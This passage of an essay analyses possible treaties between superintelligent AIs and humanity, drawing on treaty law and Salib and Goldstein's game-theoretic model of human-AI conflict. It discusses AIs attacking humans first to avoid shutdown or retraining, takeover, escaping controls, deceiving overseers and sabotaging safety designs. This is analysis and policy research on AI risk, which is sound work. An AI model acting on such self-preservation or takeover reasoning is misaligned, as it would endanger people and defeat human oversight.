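The powers that divided Africa robbed outsiders, but a society can also rob people who live under its own law. In 1942 the American government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, into camps. Many lost their farms, homes and businesses. Other Americans didn't conclude that their own houses were at risk, and property law carried on as before. The survivors received an apology and some compensation, so the law hadn't stopped protecting them entirely, but the payments came more than forty years later.

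The fear of precedent that Assadi relies on therefore arises only under certain conditions. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* says that much depends on whether an obvious line separates the victims from everyone else. If one does, each thief can expect the others to join in, and afterwards they can all treat the robbery as a special case. If the line is blurred, nobody can be sure where the robbing will stop.

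The line between humans and AIs could blur if some people had partly artificial brains, or if some AIs began as scans of human ones. Any rule about who counted as human would then make some powerful beings nervous. Humans and AIs could also have claims on the same property. If one AI has lent money against a human's house in Shanghai, another can't take the house without robbing the lender. If humans and AIs own shares in the same fund, someone has to decide which part can be taken without robbing the AIs, and the AIs may not agree.

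The AIs' excuse for robbing humans also matters. If they say that humans have no rights because they are biological, no AI has to worry. But the mouse city suggests another excuse, that humans are too slow and weak to keep what they own, and this would also apply to any AI that had fallen far behind the newest systems. If A is a thousand times faster than a human but C is a thousand times faster than A, A is in the position of the mice. An AI that can't keep upgrading itself therefore has good reason to defend the weak, though one confident that it can won't find this very frightening.

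A renunciation of Earth might make the boundary between human and AI property clearer. The LessWrong post warns against giving humans and robots different laws, or separate legal systems like those of foreign nations. A treaty that puts humans on one planet and AIs everywhere else comes close to doing that. The clear boundary would help one AI notice another's aggression, but it would also let every AI identify exactly whose property it could take without endangering its own.

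## Whether humans would be parties or only beneficiaries

Two rival AI systems, A and B, could write a treaty that leaves Earth to humans without asking any human to sign it. Suppose thirty years later A wants the Sahara, and B will agree in return for one of Jupiter's moons. If humans are only beneficiaries, A and B can make the change between themselves, as Britain and France did over Zanzibar. If humans are a party, A also needs their consent. As a party, humans could also demand that A keep the treaty, and respond to a breach by withholding whatever they had promised A.

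A human signature wouldn't stop A from taking the Sahara, just as Belgium's didn't stop Germany from invading in 1914. But it would make a private arrangement between A and B to take it a breach of their contract with humans, which might worry any other AI that had a contract with either of them.

### Rights under somebody else's treaty

States often make treaties that affect countries that aren't parties to them. The main rules for this are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties 1969*, which applies only to written agreements between states. Neither A nor humanity is a state, so the convention wouldn't govern A's promise. But A and B could copy its rules, which also suggest what a beneficiary can hope for where law works fairly well.

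Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty gives an outsider neither rights nor obligations without the outsider's consent. Article 35 adds that the outsider must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. So if A and B's treaty barred humans from ever building another superintelligence, humans would not be bound unless they had expressly agreed in writing.

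Article 36 makes it easier for an outsider to gain a right. The parties must intend to give the outsider that right, alone or as part of a group, and the outsider must assent. Its assent is presumed unless it indicates otherwise, so humans wouldn't have to hold a vote or sign anything. But the parties may attach conditions to the right. A and B could leave Earth to humans "for as long as they build no new superintelligence". If humans then built one, they would lose their right to Earth, even though they had never accepted an obligation under Article 35.

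The parties' intention matters because a treaty can benefit outsiders without giving them any rights. If A promises to stay off Earth only so that B will do the same, humans benefit but can't enforce the promise, just as a shopkeeper who benefits from a bus stop outside the shop can't sue the city for moving it.

Under Article 37, the parties can revoke an outsider's right unless someone can establish that they meant it to be irrevocable without the outsider's consent. Humans would therefore want the treaty to state that Earth is theirs by right and that A and B may not change this without their consent. Otherwise, humans would have to prove what A and B had intended in negotiations that no human attended and that might have lasted a few seconds.

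The principle worked even before the convention existed. France had long kept its customs posts back from the border near Geneva, leaving zones where Swiss trade was duty-free. The Treaty of Versailles, which Switzerland hadn't signed, described this arrangement as out of date, and in 1923 France moved its customs posts up to the border. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that France had to move them back, because Switzerland had never agreed to give up the zones.

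That ruling helped Switzerland because both countries had agreed to go to court and France was willing to obey. If A and B revoked their promise about Earth, humans would need a tribunal that could hear their complaint and force A to leave. Without one, A would keep the Sahara even though humans were right about the law.

### What it takes to be a party

The AIs would have little reason to let humans sign unless humans had something to offer. While humans can still fight, they can offer not to. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Even if humans were sure to lose, the AIs could expect only 80 per cent from fighting, so they would gain by giving humans anything up to 20 per cent to avoid the war. Humans could therefore bargain without any hope of victory, as long as they could do damage. However, the AIs might not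 believe a threat to start a war that humans were sure to lose.

An automatic system could make the threat more believable. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead-hand" system that would cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. This would hurt AIs much more than humans, since most ordinary computing uses other hardware. They also point out that even an off switch that worked only some of the time would make it riskier for AIs to attack humans. But if A had a chip factory on the Moon, the dead-hand system couldn't disable it, so this leverage would fade like the rest.

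Humans would also have to know when A had broken the treaty, which might mean relying on another AI to tell them.

If humanity were a party, someone would also have to sign for it. The Vienna Convention defines "full powers" as a document in which a state's competent authority names the person who may represent the state in making a treaty, and no authority can issue such a document for humanity.

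States are the obvious candidates, but each can bind only itself. If A made a separate treaty with each of the 193 members of the United Nations, it could look for the government that would consent for the least in return. Requiring every member to approve changes would make consent much harder for A to obtain, but it would also make mistakes in the treaty almost impossible to correct. Even if each government had a 99 per cent chance of approving a correction, independently of the others, the chance that all 193 would approve is about 14 per cent. With majority voting, A would need to persuade only 97 governments, which might not include the one whose land it wanted.

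AI companies might be more attractive partners for A early on, because they own the chips and can switch A off. But their interests differ from the public's. Salib and Goldstein note that a company that shuts down a misaligned AI keeps the benefits, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else. Similarly, a company that sold A permission to use the Sahara would keep the payment, while others would bear the consequences.

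A world body could also sign. The *1986 VCLTIO* (1986), a companion to the Vienna Convention, covers treaties that international organisations make with states or with one another, so the idea of the United Nations as a party in its own name is familiar to lawyers. But the United Nations owns no significant supply of AI chips, and its signature wouldn't make each member country a party. The Seabed Authority acts for "mankind as a whole", yet the United States has never joined it. A world body might work best as the holder of humanity's right to refuse changes, backed by the governments that control chips and weapons.

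### How trade could make peace worthwhile

Salib and Goldstein believe theirs is the first formal game-theoretic model of conflict between humans and advanced AIs. It has two players, "humans" and "AIs", although each could be a large and quarrelsome group. They point out that models of war often treat a whole country as one player.

The model is about AIs of moderate power, which might win a war against humans but might also lose. Humans can switch off a weaker AI whenever they like, and an AI that could defeat humanity without risk wouldn't need to bargain.

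Each player can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting AIs down or retraining them with different goals. A company has good reason to do this even to an AI that is only partly misaligned, because a system that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals is worth much less to it than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. The AI can foresee this, which gives it a reason to attack first.

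| AIs' payoff first, then humans' | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the one between A and B over Earth. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each. The numbers are invented, but their order follows from the plausible assumptions that the winner gains control of the loser's resources, fighting destroys part of them, and whoever strikes first has an advantage.

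Threatening to punish AIs for attacking wouldn't deter them, because they already expect humans to shut them down. Salib and Goldstein therefore ask whether humans could make peace more attractive by giving AIs rights.

A first option is to give AIs a right not to be deleted. Companies could still keep AIs working mostly on human projects, but would have to treat them better. If this arrangement gives AIs a payoff of 1,500 and humans 3,500, the AIs obey, because fighting back would get them only 1,000. Humans also prefer it to leaving the AIs alone, which would get humans only 3,000.

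This peace is fragile. The AIs need more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right could satisfy both. AIs would also have reason to doubt that the right would last, because humans would give up something every time they treated AIs better.

Salib and Goldstein think a contract between humans and AIs never to attack each other wouldn't be credible. If an AI broke the contract by destroying humanity, there would be no court to hear the case and perhaps nobody to bring it. Renouncing Earth is a promise on the same scale, so giving AIs the right to make contracts wouldn't be enough to make it binding.

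Contracts could still help by making small trades possible. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. If no court will enforce the deal, each side does best by taking what the other delivers and giving nothing back. In the model, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing, so neither side trades and each gets 1. If a court makes cheats pay damages, cheating brings in only 2, while an honest trade is worth 3 to each side.

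For this to work, AIs would also need the right to own property, since otherwise anyone could confiscate what they earned. And they would need the right to sue people who damaged them, or humans could get better terms by threatening to destroy them. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which jailed rich merchants and took their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with anyone in Portugal, because they couldn't recover their loans once the borrower was in prison.

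One trade is worth far less than a successful attack, but the two sides can keep trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. Even then, an AI that expects humans to attack does better by attacking as well. But if each side expects the other to trade, neither wants a war. Salib and Goldstein hope that giving AIs legal rights would help create that expectation.

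The model is too favourable to peace because an AI that attacks ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. A real AI would probably keep its earlier earnings. In a shorter version of the game in the article's appendix, three rounds of trade earn each side 12 and an attack leaves the attacker with 10 in total, so the players never attack. But an AI entering the last round has already earned 8. If it could keep that and gain 10 more by attacking, it would have 18, and it would attack. A long history of profitable trade therefore doesn't protect humans by itself. For peace to last, the AIs must at every point expect more from future trade with humans than from an attack.

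They also have to value the future enough. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But with a discount factor δ from one trade to the next, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. An AI that traded once a year would have to give next year's gains at least 99.94 per cent of the weight of this year's, while one that traded every day would need to give them only about 80 per cent. Since Salib and Goldstein expect humans and AIs to make billions of agreements, impatience is probably a smaller problem for their argument than the possibility that humans will run out of things to sell.

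### When humans have little left to sell

Humans could sell AIs land or minerals, but could sell each plot only once. Salib and Goldstein accept that peace would then depend on the value of human work.

They think this work could remain valuable even if AIs became better at everything. Suppose an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and is short of computer chips. Running a repair robot would use chips it could use to find primes. So the AI hires people to maintain its servers and pays them with something it can produce with few chips, such as a vaccine formula. It might do this however intelligent it became, because there are always more primes to find.

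If the AI is short of energy instead, the argument fails, because keeping people alive uses the resource the AI most needs. Salib and Goldstein write that such an AI would seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". A and B want to surround the Sun with collectors, which suggests that they would be short of energy. They might not be, since a powerful AI could also solve its energy problem and become short of chips again.

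Even if AIs continued to hire people, the pay might not be enough to live on. An AI won't pay a human more than it would cost to do the job another way. If a simple robot with an outdated chip could maintain the servers for a cent a day, a human couldn't charge more than a cent a day.

Renouncing Earth would make trade harder still. The people in the example are useful because they live near the servers. If A and B moved all their equipment into space, people in Ohio could no longer repair it. A and B might still buy ideas or art by radio, if they wanted any. Keeping AIs away from Earth would protect humans from careless industry, but it could also end the trade that was supposed to give AIs a reason for peace.

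Humans would be in a weaker position if they faced two AIs instead of one. Suppose A and B attacked together and divided the 5,000. Each would get 2,500, so at 3 a trade, 834 future trades would be enough for each to prefer peace. But A can also trade with B, so human goods are worth only what they add to the best deal A could get from B. If that is 0.01 a trade, it would take 250,000 trades to match the gain from attacking. However, if B traded heavily with humans and A traded very little, B would have a reason to defend its customers.

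Salib and Goldstein also consider an AI that uses its new rights to grow rich and then becomes so powerful that it no longer needs humans. Humans might have had a chance against it at the start but would have none by the end, so the rights would have made things worse. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would make AIs' rights conditional on duties. For example, an AI might have to get human approval before improving itself and disclose how it used its computing power. It would have no general right to copy itself. The law might also forbid AIs from getting better at some jobs that humans still do best. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, since many violations would do no immediate harm.

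These duties are meant to stop any AI from becoming as powerful as A or B. If the duties fail, Salib and Goldstein's reasons for peace largely disappear, and A and B would need some other reason to include humans in their treaty.

### Bargaining while humans own the chips

Humans' best chance to become a party would therefore come before A and B are stronger than humanity, while companies and governments still own the computers that AIs run on. In 2025 Lukas Finnveden and researchers at Redwood Research wrote about offering deals to misaligned AIs during this period. Under such a deal, humans would pay an AI for admitting that it had goals of its own or for doing honest work on safety. An AI that expected a newer system to replace it soon might prefer a modest payment to a small chance of taking over the world.

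The AI would have little legal reason to trust the offer. As Salib and Goldstein explain, AIs today have no legal rights or duties and are the property of the companies that make them. An AI therefore can't enforce a contract, and if someone paid it anyway, its owner could take the money.

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AIs by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in an AI, a body of water or land. A company can still keep a promise to an AI under these laws, but the AI has no legal recourse if the company breaks it.

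A company could make the promise to a human instead. American law lets people leave money in trust for the care of a dog, with a human trustee to spend it. A company might similarly give money to a foundation that had to spend it on whatever a particular AI wanted, although it isn't clear that a court would extend this law to AIs. The AI would be a beneficiary, and would depend on humans much as humans would depend on A and B.

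The AI would also have to decide whether the offer was real, because companies test AIs in invented situations, and offering a reward for a confession would make a good test. A company that wanted AIs to believe its offers might need to mark them in a way it never used in tests. It would have to keep to that rule for years before the mark was much evidence that an offer was real.

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs rights early, before any of them is dangerous. Humans could take everything a weak AI produces, so paying it instead would be some evidence that they intend to keep trading. This evidence would be weaker if trade was already more profitable for humans than coercion. But Salib and Goldstein say in a note that AIs would then at least learn that humans had a selfish reason to keep the peace.

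They don't think early rights would leave humans trapped. They expect that if AIs tried to take over and failed, people would quickly agree that sharing the world with AIs was no longer safe, and would override the rights. That is probably correct, but AIs can work it out too. A peaceful AI would know that it might lose everything because of what another AI had done. This would give it reason to watch other AIs closely and not to rely on its rights.

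In an early deal, humans would gain little from an AI's promise to leave Earth alone in fifty years if that AI will be obsolete in two. The AI could instead offer something humans can use now, such as a method for detecting hidden goals in other AIs. Or it could help design an arbiter that rejects any treaty change that humans haven't approved. That would make humans a party in practice, even if A and B later stopped caring what humans thought. A misaligned AI might sabotage the design, so humans would want to check it with tools and systems that the AI hadn't influenced.

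### Protection without a signature

People can be fairly secure in a society they have no say in running. Salib and Goldstein observe that American courts enforce contracts for foreign companies and for immigrants who can't vote. Governments rarely impose ruinous taxes on these groups, because they would lose the benefits of doing business with them. Salib and Goldstein use this to suggest that AIs might not need the vote. If AIs ran the Solar System, humans would be the ones without a vote, and they couldn't count on AIs benefiting from doing business with them. But some of an immigrant's security comes from voters who would object to robbing immigrants even if it were profitable, and some AIs might likewise object to robbing humans.

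If B cares about humans, it can refuse to release A from the treaty, so humans may not need a veto of their own. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Elara-3 has roughly this role for the United States and its allies. This arrangement protects humans only while B stays strong and keeps caring about them.

Being only a beneficiary has one advantage over being a party. A party can consent to changes, which gives A a reason to seek its consent. An AI that could persuade most voters, or flatter a few dozen ministers, might get humans to sign over the Sahara. American workers can't sign away their right to the minimum wage, partly because employers would otherwise ask them to. B could likewise treat Earth as something humans can't give up, even if A persuades them to.

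But B would then also overrule humans who had thought carefully and really did want to sell. Even if B cared about people, it would be making decisions for them, as parents do for their children. It might also be slightly wrong about what was good for them, and if humans were only beneficiaries, they would have no means of correcting it. A treaty that required consent from both B and humans would be safer than one that relied on either alone, because A would have to deceive two very different kinds of mind, and B couldn't give away the Sahara just because it had decided that people would be happier elsewhere.
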